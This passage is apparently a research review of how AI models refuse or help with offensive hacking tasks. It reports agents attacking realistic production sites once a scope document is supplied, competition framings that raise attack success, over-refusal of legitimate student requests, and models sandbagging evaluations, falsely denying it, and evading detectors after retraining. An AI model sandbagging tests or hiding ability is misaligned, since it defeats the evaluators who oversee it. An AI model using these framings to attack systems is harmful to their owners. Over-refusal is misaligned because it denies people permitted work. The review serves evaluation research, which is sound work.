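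| Complied: neutral wording | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| Answered correctly: neutral wording | 55% | 52% | 33% |

A refusal rate depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Claude complied with between 8% and 93% of requests, depending on who wrote them and how. HarmBench uses blunt prompts, such as a request for instructions to break into someone's online accounts, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda doubt that real attackers write that way.

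Wording alone does not explain the gap between the two forms of the same task. The neutral requests give platform details, such as the operating system, that the short statements of intent leave out, and a model might be more willing to answer a specific technical question whatever its purpose. A few of the neutral requests also present the user as a system administrator, but the paper has no separate results for them.

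Refusals explain few of the wrong answers. Claude refused 7% of the neutral requests, so even if it had answered all of those correctly, its score would have risen only from 55% to 62%. The other wrong answers were mistakes. The researchers argue that the risk from such assistance was moderate at the time, partly because of this limited accuracy.

In the student contest, an earlier version of the same Claude model refused 19.5% of the students' requests, while the version tested here refused 7% of attack-related requests phrased in neutral terms. The gap may not be real, because the two studies used different versions and different ways of detecting refusals. Still, these results don't suggest that refusals fell mainly on attackers.

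*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a September 2026 test in which Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to each of six models. The prompts cover eight kinds of attacker capability and use 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged each reply and marked it as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

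A response counts as a violation only if the model is willing to help and able to say something specific. The 44% may therefore understate how often the model complied, because it leaves out any requests the model agreed to but answered vaguely. The low figures for the best two models show that they seldom gave usable help with these prompts, but not whether they could have. They also don't show whether those models are useful to defenders, since a model that refused everything would score zero. Oathout and colleagues recognize this problem, and Scale's testers write four prompts on the same topic to check that a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that models differ and that careful testing reveals the differences.

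The two Scale projects also differ on what counts as the right answer. In the misuse test, graders score a request on what it asks for, even if the user says "I am a penetration tester." In the contest study, the model is expected to help because the student has a right to ask. Llama's refusal to write the password tool counts as an error there, but writing the same tool could count as a violation in the misuse test. Linder and colleagues complain that earlier refusal tests mostly label prompts safe or unsafe without enough justification. Scale's written rules partly address that complaint, but a model that sees only the text still can't satisfy both standards.

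### From one reply to a finished task

Single requests are good for measuring sensitivity to wording, because a researcher can change one sentence and hold everything else fixed, as Kucherenko and colleagues did. They are also good for studying over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, if someone has independently established that the requests are legitimate. The contest data meet that condition unusually well, despite the problems with the detector.

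Results from single requests may not predict what an agent would do. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent, unlike a student, can't rephrase a refused request and may fail silently. But some harnesses respond to a refusal. Erdem's, for example, repeated that the work was authorized and let the run continue.

The 12.2% refusal rate also cannot be used as an agent's chance of stopping at each step, which would imply that only about 27% of agents get through ten steps. It is an average over the requests students happened to make during a contest, and the rates for different tasks ranged from zero to 43.8%. A single prompt lacks the history of commands and results that can trigger a filter late in a long run. Filters matter more now than they did for the 2024 models. In the agent tests by Saebo and colleagues, providers' filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of refusals by closed models.

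It is unknown how much refusals hindered the students in practice. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its contest score, but they report no result.

A helpful reply can also fall well short of a completed task. Lukošiūtė and Swanda ran some of the scripts that the models wrote and confirmed that they worked. But each script did one small job that the researchers had already chosen, such as searching a system for stored keys. An agent has to work out which job comes next and recover when something fails. In most of the failed runs that Koyalwar audited, the agent had found the right flaw but could not finish.

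## Agent experiments that vary the stated permission or the target

Unlike a chat model answering a single request, an agent can look at a system before deciding whether to attack it. Researchers can therefore vary the target as well as the wording of the request. For example, they can give an agent the same task at a different web address, or present the task as a competition exercise, and record whether the agent goes ahead.

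### Toy servers at real addresses

Jones and colleagues built their benchmark on the idea that an agent should judge the target as well as the request. They sort targets into three classes. Red targets are government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, which agents should always refuse to attack. Green targets are plainly fake, such as competition servers and local practice systems, and agents should always be willing to test them. Everything else is yellow, and whether an agent should proceed depends on context. The researchers say most security work is yellow, so the framework has no fixed rule for the hardest decisions.

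Eight models ran in OpenAI's Codex harness and could execute commands without asking. All 29 challenges involved organizations in the red class, such as an airport or a water utility. In the easy setting, 20 bare practice pages each contained a planted weakness and appeared either at a local address or at a real organization's address. The medium setting put the same weaknesses on detailed pages that matched the organization's website and sat among its real content. In the hard setting, agents got nine real websites with nothing planted, and were only allowed to look around and write a plan for testing. Each model had five runs per challenge.

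| Model | Refused: toy server, production address | Refused: realistic site, production address | Called the realistic site real when asked | Refused: real site, plan only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | at most 5% | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 85% | 0% |
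| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | at most 5% | 25% | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | at most 5% | 35% | 4% |

This is close to the reverse of what the researchers wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time when the target was a crude dummy page and never when the page looked like part of a working hospital or power company website. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time in the realistic setting. (The conference abstract by Jones and colleagues gives 0% for all six, but only three had no refusals at all.)

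For the fourth column, the researchers cut each transcript off after the agent's first view of the site and asked the model whether this was a production or a test system. The models mostly answered correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 called the site real 85% of the time, yet it never refused. The question may have prompted a judgment that the agent didn't make while working, so these figures measure only how often a model could recognize the type of system when asked.

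The address still strongly influenced that judgement. When the realistic pages appeared at a local address, no model identified them as production more than 15% of the time. This is a problem for the researchers' main proposal, that agents should examine the target and refuse based on what they find, because an agent that misjudges the target after examining it is no safer than one that never examines it.

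In 18 of the 800 realistic runs at production addresses, the agent checked its surroundings and then refused, which is the behavior Jones and colleagues wanted to see. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex produced 16 of those 18 refusals. Together the two models refused 83 times, so even they usually refused without checking first.

The figure of 18 measures how agents reached their decisions more than how safe the decisions were. Every target appeared to be in the red class, where refusal is the right answer however the agent reaches it, and by that standard at least 83 runs ended correctly. The prompt also told agents to begin by exploring the site, so an agent that followed its instructions would count as aware of its surroundings even if it was not considering whether to refuse.

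### Why the same models reversed

Differences between the prompts, which the paper prints in full, may explain the reversal. The prompt in the easy setting describes the agent as a security researcher and includes an address and an instruction to exploit any weakness as fully as possible. It sets no limits and mentions no permission. The realistic prompt gives the agent the same role but reads like the paperwork for a professional assessment, with a defined scope and rules about where active testing is allowed. It doesn't name anyone who approved the work, so the agent has to infer permission from the form of the document.

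The researchers needed the rules to keep agents from attacking the real pages around the planted ones, but the rules also changed the behaviour the test was measuring.

They conclude that stating a scope and rules is extremely effective at getting models to comply. The wording probably mattered, because the site was also more realistic, which should have made refusal more likely. But the request also became milder. The easy prompt calls for full exploitation, while the realistic one asks the agent to test a feature and report what it finds. No run combined the easy prompt's demand with the realistic prompt's rules, so we can't tell how much of the drop in refusals came from implied permission and how much from asking for less.

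Results from the hard setting suggest that the strength of the request affects refusals. The prompt there has nearly the same scope and rules but asks only for a plan, and GPT-5.2's refusals fell from 62% to 13%. This evidence is weak because the hard setting also has different targets and only 45 runs per model.

The researchers also asked models afterwards why they had complied. In the hard setting, most answers cited the scope and rules, which fits the researchers' conclusion. However, 69% also cited a defensive purpose that the prompt had not stated, so the other reasons may be invented too. The Gemini models provided better evidence of how training shapes behaviour. After finding a weakness in what appeared to be a production site, they kept searching for a flag, as if every hacking task were a competition.

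### What the utility score can hide

The benchmark's utility score is proficiency at the local address multiplied by one minus the refusal rate at the production address. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time and has a utility of 13%, which implies a proficiency of about 87%. Nemotron refused only 3% of the time and has a utility of 2%, which implies a proficiency of about 2%. Both models would be of little use to a security team, Claude Opus 4.5 because it usually refuses and Nemotron because its proficiency is low. The three models that always refused score zero whatever their skill, and a later change in their safeguards could raise their scores sharply.

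The score is also an estimate of success at the production address rather than a count, because it assumes that the model refuses tasks it can solve and tasks it can't at the same rate. If Opus could solve 87% of the tasks and refused 85%, its real success rate at the production address could be as low as 2%, if it refused almost only tasks it could solve, or as high as 15%, if it solved every task it attempted. For Gemini 3 Flash, the range is about 10% to 30%, and the published score is 24%.

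A high score isn't necessarily a good sign either. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 74% is the highest in the group, but the researchers attribute it to a general reluctance to refuse offensive work, not to better judgement about targets. That reluctance raises the score in the easy setting because the target really is a dummy. In the realistic setting, it led the model to go ahead almost every time.

### Presenting the same attack as a competition

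A cleaner comparison keeps the task the same and changes only the framing. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), since updated with 2026 models, gave command-line agents malicious tasks on a small isolated network. Of these, 74 named a technique and 26 required a whole chain of attacks. Several agents attempted each task twice, once as written and once presented as a competition exercise. The researchers counted an agent as having started a task if it used at least one tool, and they checked automatically whether the attack worked.

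| Model and harness | Started, single techniques | Succeeded, single techniques | Started, attack chains | Succeeded, attack chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 47% → 80% | 22% → 50% | 23% → 42% | 15% → 27% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 49% → 65% | 31% → 39% | 15% → 31% | 12% → 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, ReAct | 70% → 91% | 51% → 65% | 15% → 27% | 4% → 12% |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 92% → 82% | 51% → 62% | 62% → 12% | 23% → 8% |
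| GPT-4o, OpenClaw | 84% → 84% | 43% → 36% | 65% → 85% | 8% → 35% |

Opus 4.7 more than doubled its success rate on single techniques. Greater willingness to start explains only part of the increase, because the success rate among started runs also rose, from 46% to 63%. One likely reason is that runs in which the agent looked around and then refused still counted as started, so the framing may also have prevented some of these later refusals.

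GPT-4o doesn't fit the pattern. With the competition framing, it started 12% of the attack chains in one harness, down from 62%, and 85% in another, up from 65%. The samples are small, with each agent trying each chain once and each chain counting for almost four percentage points, but a fall from 16 chains to 3 is too large to explain by chance alone. The effect of a framing seems to depend on the harness as well as the model.

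Results for newer models are also mixed. Saebo and colleagues tested added context by presenting each of 50 tasks as a lab assignment, work for a security team, a client's penetration test or a benchmark for AI models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model changed little. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky tasks without added context, but between 20.8% and 50.6% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky task, but the share of safe tasks it helped with fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%.

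### When wording changes skill

A change in a prompt can also affect a score without affecting refusals. An early demonstration is *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (Anurin, Ng and colleagues, 2024), which tested 14 models on 15 original hacking challenges in 80 agent configurations. The researchers varied the format in which an agent had to write its commands, a change unrelated to permission. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with XML, a format that marks text with tags, than with JSON, a format for structured data. Other models, including Claude 3 Opus, performed about equally well in every format.

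In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) had three open models run penetration tests on networks containing honeypots, which are decoy systems built to trap attackers. Adding advice to the prompt on how to recognize honeypots raised the share that the models identified correctly from 19% to 97%.

The 3CB paper treats a refusal as another sign that the tester hasn't found the right set-up. It therefore reports each model's best configuration on each challenge, and counts a model as capable of a challenge if any attempt in any configuration succeeded. This suits a worst-case estimate, because a determined attacker would also try several set-ups. But choosing the best of several small samples inflates the success rate. If a model succeeds half the time in all three formats and has ten runs in each, its best format will show about 63% on average. Trying more formats also doesn't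 help if a filter blocks them all, and the paper acknowledges that safety filters hid the true ability of OpenAI's o1 models.

In studies of authorization, a higher solve rate under a new framing doesn't prove that the old one caused refusals, because the new wording may have suited the model better. The researchers also found that many apologies in their logs were for incompetence, though a keyword detector might count them as refusals.

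### Reconciling the agent results with the student contest

Campbell and colleagues found that authorization claims were linked with more refusals in student contest data, and suggested that agents might react the same way to a system prompt that describes them as authorized. In most of the agent results, however, stated authorization was linked with fewer refusals. Five differences between the studies could explain this.

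The same model often refuses less once it has tools. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B identical harmful requests in both settings, and its refusal rate fell from 58% in chat to 3% as an agent. They then added the parts of the agent's prompt one at a time to three small models and measured how well the models' internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama scored 0.927 in chat and 0.933 with a description of its role as an agent, but only 0.740 with the full prompt, which included machine-readable descriptions of its tools. Rewriting those descriptions as ordinary text raised the score to 0.885. A longer chat prompt had little effect, so prompt length doesn't explain the drop. The researchers suggest that models learn to treat the machine-readable format as a cue to act.

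In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in five open models asked to do harmful tasks in finance, healthcare, education and law. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Their prompts for the tool setting named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

These studies explain why agents refuse less overall, but not why a claim of permission would raise refusals in chat and lower them in agents, because neither tested that combination. Their tasks also weren't mainly about hacking.

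**System prompt or user's message.** In the contest, the students made the claims themselves. A claim in the system prompt comes from whoever set up the agent, so there is some reason for a model to give it more weight than an unknown user's claim. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that changing the system prompt changed the safety of tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points across six frontier models, depending on the model. But the study did not test the same words in a user's message, a limitation it acknowledges. Placement is therefore a plausible but almost untested explanation.

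The contest models date from 2024, so developers might have fixed the problem since. But a difference between model generations can't explain the results for GPT-4o, which appears in both the contest and the study by Luo and colleagues. As an agent, it reacted to the competition framing in opposite ways in two harnesses. Claims of permission don't always help with newer models either. Opus 5.5 became less helpful with added context, and *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that a 2026 Gemma model produced fewer usable patches when the prompt said the work was authorized.

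The explanation with the most support is that the effect of claimed permission depends on how the task sounds. Most contest prompts were mild, and the models refused only 11.6% of those that didn't mention authorization. A claim of permission could therefore lower refusals by at most 11.6 points, but it could raise them much more by making an ordinary request seem sensitive. In the agent studies, the task usually sounds like an attack already, so the claim adds little alarm and may give the model a reason to comply. The results for Opus 5.5 and Terra fit this explanation, since the added context reduced one model's help with safe tasks and the other's refusals of risky ones. However, each effect appeared in only one model, and three others hardly changed.

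A task's wording can matter more than the framing around it. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, agents started work on 44% of tasks that stated only a malicious goal and 72% of tasks that named a technique. The competition framing raised the rate for tasks that named a technique by about 10 percentage points.

A competition framing describes the target as fake, while an authorization claim describes it as real and says its owner has agreed. A model could reasonably believe one and doubt the other. The contest study grouped both under one label, so its results would not show a difference between them.

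Erdem found no lasting refusals using a harness that repeated the claim of authorization after an early refusal, whereas each contest prompt got one answer. Repetition can matter as much as framing. When Luo and colleagues gave agents five attempts at each named-technique task, the share of tasks that an agent started at least once was about 14 percentage points higher than with a single attempt. But retries can't explain the effect of the competition framing, because that comparison used one attempt in both conditions.

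The conflict is probably smaller than it appears. The contest data are weak evidence that a claim of permission causes refusals, and neither Jones and colleagues nor Erdem isolated its effect in agents. The best-controlled comparisons add context to identical tasks, and they show that it can either increase or reduce refusals. The best current explanation for the difference is how alarming the task sounds, and the agent setting is likely the second best.

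### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The missing experiment would give every model identical tasks under four framings:

- **Neutral:** the task alone, with harmless filler to match the length of the other prompts.
- **Competition:** the target is a practice system built for a contest.
- **Authorized:** the system's owner has approved the test.
- **Openly malicious:** the user wants to harm the owner.

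Each framing should appear in the system prompt in some runs and in the user's message in others, and each model should be given the tasks both in chat and as an agent, for a total of 16 conditions. All targets should be isolated practice systems, even under the malicious framing. The tasks should range from reading logs to writing exploits, and experts should rate their sensitivity in advance. Each framing should be worded several ways so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

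The harness should never respond to a refusal with encouragement. Researchers should record the first outcome and then, as a separate measurement, resend the same prompt to see how often the answer changes by chance.

Refusals need a definition that works for both chat models and agents. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a chat model may say it lacks the tools for a job and then explain how to do it. That response shows a limit on ability, not a refusal on grounds of harm. An agent can also write a refusal and still run the command, so researchers would have to check its actions as well as its text. They should count partial work, blocks by filters and solved tasks separately. They should also include a version of each model that doesn't refuse, where one exists. If a framing raises that version's solve rate, the wording is affecting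 skill, as in 3CB.

Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Chat or agent | The same claim raises refusals in chat and lowers them in agents |
| Placement | The claim lowers refusals in the system prompt and raises them in the user's message |
| Model generation | Older and newer models react in opposite ways under the same conditions |
| Task wording | The claim raises refusals on mild tasks and lowers them on alarming ones |
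| Retries | The conflict disappears when only first attempts count |

More than one of these could be true, so the researchers have to test the conditions in combination instead of one at a time. The malicious framing shows whether a model responds to stated purpose. A model that follows the content-based framework of Linder and colleagues should refuse equally often under all four framings, because the requested actions are the same. To test the approach that Jones and colleagues favour, the researchers would also have to vary the target, since an agent that follows that approach should refuse to attack a hospital's system even when the prompt says its owner has agreed.

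To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 12% to 22%, roughly the gap in the contest data, each condition needs about 220 independent runs. The eight agent conditions would then need 1,760 runs per model, which would cost less than $4,000 at the cap of $2.10 a run that Kassianik and colleagues used for most of their Cybench tests. Finding enough tasks would be harder than paying for the runs. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so 220 attempts spread over 20 tasks would provide much less information than one attempt at each of 220 tasks.

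## Models altered to refuse less, and losses without a visible refusal

Third parties publish copies of many open-weight models, altered so that they seldom refuse. Testing such a less-restricted derivative beside the original, or stock, model could show how many points the stock model loses because of safety training. It could also reveal losses that refusals don't explain. For example, a model might attempt every hacking task but score lower because training has made it vague about how security flaws work. A study of four such pairs found a wide gap in two, but little reason to attribute it to safety training.

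### Four pairs of models on the same tasks

In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, Isaac David and Arthur Gervais of University College London gave each model 30 small tasks on deliberately flawed code in a closed test environment. The tasks were divided equally among locating a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, proving that it can be triggered, verifying a patch, and writing a report for the people who would fix it. Automatic checks decided success. Each model attempted each task five times, and the largest stock model repeated the whole set under two further prompts, making 1,500 security runs in total. As a control, the researchers ran the same pairs 800 times on ordinary coding tasks, such as fixing a parsing error. The coding columns below combine the two sets of control tasks.

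| Model | Security, stock | Security, derivative | Coding, stock | Coding, derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1% | 0% |

The Gemma 31B derivative solved 21 of 150 security runs and the stock model solved one, a difference far too large to be chance. The stock model had not been refusing, although the two scores alone might suggest that it had. The logs of all 600 Gemma 31B security runs contain no refusal, full or partial, and no step that the model visibly held back from.

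The stock model lost its points later in the task. In one run it opened the right file and wrote a plausible report, but named the wrong function. It named the right function or other code element in 41% of runs, compared with 81% for the derivative.

The gap isn't specific to security either. The stock model solved none of its 100 coding runs and the derivative solved 39, a gap about three times as wide as on security. The security gap is narrower partly because no Gemma version solved any task that involved triggering a flaw or verifying a patch. On the other 18 security tasks, the gap is 22 percentage points, still smaller than in coding. Training a model to avoid hacking is unlikely to explain why it fails at coding tasks such as fixing a parsing error.

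The stock model's score of zero on 100 small coding runs is also suspiciously low for a model of this size. The harness, or the way the model was packaged, probably hurt its performance. David and Gervais found direct evidence of this in an earlier, stricter version of their harness, where the stock model failed all 50 runs on a ten-task subset because of malformed commands and repeated file listings. The derivative failed only one run this way. The more forgiving harness used for the main results removed these errors, but the stock model still solved none of the 50 runs.

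Stating that the work was authorized didn't help. The stock Gemma 31B failed all 150 runs with a prompt describing the task as local, authorized and defensive. It also failed all 50 runs with each of three other wordings, which were tested on the ten-task subset. A claim of permission can help only in runs that a model fails because it doubts it has permission, and there were no such runs here. This result is compatible with the experiments by Luo and colleagues, where the agents that did better under a competition framing had often declined to start without it.

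The study provides little evidence about exploit-writing, the part of hacking where safeguards are usually strictest. Both Gemma versions scored zero on proving that a flaw can be triggered, the closest of the five groups to writing an exploit. The logs would still have shown an open refusal, but the scores could not have revealed a loss of performance without one because they could not fall below zero.

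### When to blame safety training

David and Gervais require four conditions before they will attribute a gap to the effect of safety training on security work:

1. The derivative succeeds more often than the stock model on the same tasks.
2. The stock model refuses or suppresses steps more often, or its logs show more omissions specific to security.
3. The stock model falls behind in steps that security work requires, and not just through general trouble with planning or tools.
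4. Ordinary coding tasks show no comparable gap.

Both Gemma pairs meet the first condition but fail the fourth. The second condition is also doubtful for Gemma 31B because its logs contain no refusals or suppressed steps, but the researchers base their verdict on the coding controls. The Qwen and Llama pairs fail the first condition because the derivatives did worse than the original models. For Qwen, the original had only eight successes and the derivative three, a difference that could easily be chance.

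Without the coding runs, the Gemma results would have looked like strong evidence that safety training suppresses hacking skill without causing visible refusals. Any study that compares a stock model with an altered one needs a similar control, which takes little extra work because the harness is already running.

An altered model would be a perfect comparison only if the alteration removed refusals and changed nothing else. The Llama derivative fell far short of this, with tool failures accounting for 124 of its 150 security runs, compared with 35 for the stock model. Its 0% score is therefore no better a measure of unrestricted skill than the stock model's 3.3%. Third parties also compress and package the derivatives in their own ways, which can change scores.

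Damage to the derivative can hide a real loss of ability from safety training, and a general improvement in the derivative can look like such a loss. A derivative can also take actions that the stock model would not. For example, the altered 26B Gemma did something the researchers classed as unsafe in 5.3% of its security runs. A developer's own helpful-only version has a better-documented history than a third party's copy, but its training also differs from the production model's, so it needs the same controls.

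### Partial answers, early stopping and low effort

Some safety training aims to avoid refusals while still withholding the dangerous part of an answer. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that scores the model's answer instead of classifying the request as one to answer or refuse. The model loses reward in proportion to how harmful its answer is, and gains reward for helping the user directly or indirectly. GPT-5, trained this way, flatly refused less often than the older o3 and more often gave safe alternatives or partial answers without actionable detail.

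This is usually better for the user, who gets something instead of nothing. In a capture-the-flag task, though, a correct general account of a flaw scores zero, just as a refusal does, and a phrase detector misses it because it contains no apology.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of how models handle requests that could serve good or bad ends, sorts responses into four modes: a refusal, a high-level answer on the requested topic, a concrete answer to a safer version of the task, and a direct answer. In a hacking test, only a direct answer is likely to produce a flag, and a refusal detector reliably finds only refusals, so high-level and reframed answers would count as lack of skill. *OpenSafeIntent* also found that abstract answers can reveal weak points and useful mechanisms, so an answer that scores zero isn't necessarily harmless. Both works study answers to prompts, so it remains unclear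 how often an agent gives high-level or reframed answers during a long hacking run.

Developers can also reduce a model's help without telling the user. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, published on June 9, 2026, described a safeguard that limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models and that "will not be visible to the user." By June 11, Anthropic had amended the card, and the safeguard now hands such requests to a weaker Opus model. The company's cybersecurity safeguards were visible from the start, but an outside tester who encountered a hidden safeguard of this kind could not have told whether the model was restricted or weak.

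Other losses without a visible refusal, such as the premature finishes in Erdem's study, have nothing to do with safety. ExploitBench counters early stopping with a prompt that tells the agent to keep trying. Low effort is harder to detect, because an agent can use its whole budget on low-effort attempts. The checks in this table can help separate the causes.

| Shortfall | What the log may show | A useful check |
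|---|---|---|
| Safe partial answer | A sound general account without the decisive detail | Set an equally hard task with no harmful use |
| Early stopping | A claim to be finished with budget left | Tell the agent that the task is unsolved and let it continue |
| Low effort | Obvious next steps left untried | Repeat with a larger budget and a request for thorough work |
| Sandbagging | Possibly nothing unusual | Change what the model believes about the test |

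### Sandbagging by refusal

Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test, whether by the model's own choice or because someone trained it to. In sandbagging by refusal, the model declines a task or pretends to be unable to do it, so that the tester never measures the ability. The wording may be identical to that of an ordinary refusal, but the trigger is the test rather than how harmful the request seems. Sandbagging should therefore weaken or disappear when the model has no reason to think that anyone is measuring its ability, while ordinary refusals should occur in everyday use as well.

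Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can underperform selectively when instructed to. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they told a model to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it got questions wrong that it answered correctly under control instructions. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would sandbag without being told to.

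*Lessons from a Chimp* describes another early experiment, in which a model underperformed without being told to. The researchers gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and a notice that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It did worse than without the notice, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In a student project that extended this work, *Systematic Sandbagging Evaluations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the model's accuracy fell to between 18% and 24% when a high score would supposedly lead to limits on its autonomy or capabilities, but stayed at 96% to 97% when a high score would supposedly improve its capabilities. The effect was weaker when the set-up didn't encourage the model to reason about a goal.

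These experiments are closer to spontaneous sandbagging, but the prompt still supplied both the motive and the link between the score and its consequence, neither of which is included in a typical hacking test.

Deliberately failing may also be harder for models when writing code than when answering questions. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) placed models in contexts designed to induce underperformance. Some wrote in their reasoning that they intended to sandbag, then produced correct code anyway. This is mildly reassuring for tests of exploit-writing, though a model trained to fail at hacking tasks can easily do so.

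### The UK auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built such a model for the most detailed public exercise in catching sandbaggers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were underperforming, and on which tests.

Two of the five models sandbagged. "Cedar" imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks unless a password appeared in its input. "Oak" underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks, and an inconspicuous detail in the formatting of its instructions restored its performance. The passwords let the first team prove that the models still had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag but had features meant to arouse suspicion. One overused double negatives, one drifted between languages,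 and one was a small model padded to look large.

The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading logs, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Of the five models, they judged only Oak correctly, after prompting raised its hacking score by eight points. They wrongly suspected all three honest models and named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

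In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. They fine-tuned all but one on a single worked example from a test and looked for a jump in the score. This exposed Cedar and cleared one honest model, but the auditors no longer flagged Oak. They had run out of time to train it on a hacking example, and they became less suspicious when training on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. They ended with two of five correct, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

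Later analysis showed that training Oak on one worked hacking example would have raised its score by about 35 points. Taylor and colleagues think this would have been enough to reveal that Oak was holding back. But the password restored only 13 points, so the jump would have overstated how much ability Oak was hiding. Training sometimes improved honest models too, one by 10 points on difficult science questions. A jump after training therefore shows that the earlier score was too low, but not that the model was holding back.

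Training the models to comply with harmful requests brought refusals close to zero but raised none of their scores. A model that never refuses can therefore still be sandbagging, so neither an altered derivative nor a helpful-only version is guaranteed to show full ability. Taylor and colleagues list this kind of training as a possible cause of sandbagging, since it might remove open refusals but leave a hidden reluctance. Earlier studies recovered hidden performance with similar training, possibly because their training examples were closer to the tests.

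Two sandbagging models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a general detection rate. The game may also have been unrealistically hard for the auditors in one respect, because the first team trained the underperformance in directly. The models never had to reason about underperforming, so there was no incriminating reasoning to find. On the other hand, a model that sandbags for its own purposes might resist the training that exposed Cedar.

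### How well detectors work

Researchers have since tried other ways to catch sandbagging, but several of the high detection rates they first measured fell under harder tests. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* found that probes trained to recognise deception caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and dishonest examples came from different models. They caught only 2% when both came from the same model, because they had learned to tell the models apart.

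A more promising approach is to ask the same question in several forms. *Same Question, Different Lies* argues that a model with a real gap in its knowledge fails in the same way each time, but one that is pretending has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices are inconsistent. The method needs no access to the model's internals. In the tests of *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a check of this kind caught 67% of sandbagging and wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases. These rates are good, but if only one case in 20 were sandbagging, nearly three in five alarms would be false.

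A detector can also fail once someone adapts a model to avoid it. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained small models to fail mathematics problems whenever the prompt mentioned an external audit. A detector that compared answers to prompts with and without the audit scored 0.978, where 0.5 is chance. After two rounds of retraining aimed at that detector, it scored 0.560, although the models still lost most of their accuracy when the prompt mentioned the audit. Probes did no better, and those trained against the unmodified model flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models, so they were detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging.

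The study also qualifies the finding that a little training restores a hidden ability. When Soopal and colleagues trained one of their models on 50 correct solutions that did not mention an audit, its accuracy under audit did not recover. In an earlier trial with a different model and only 25 questions, training on examples that did mention an audit recovered 20 points. This fits the result for Oak, which did not improve after training on other tasks. The worked examples have to match the conditions under which the model underperforms, and a tester may not know those conditions.

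Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is easy but unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to a group of models that included Cedar and Oak. Cedar and two others falsely denied having a password that changed their behaviour. The unmodified Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three questions, including one about holding back on capture-the-flag tasks.

Psychologists have long used multiple-choice tests to detect feigned memory loss. Someone who knows nothing scores at chance, so a score well below chance means that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, a guesser would get 15 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small models that had been told to underperform. Their scores didn't fall below chance, because they tended to favour a particular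 position in the list rather than avoid the correct answer. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), treats that habit as a possible warning sign, but acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

The below-chance test is useless for most hacking tasks. A random guess at a hidden flag almost never succeeds, so an honest failure and a deliberate one both score zero.

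### Sandbagging that nobody asked for

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that someone trained, instructed or pressured to underperform. It shows that sandbagging is possible and hard to detect, but it can't show how often it happens in ordinary tests.

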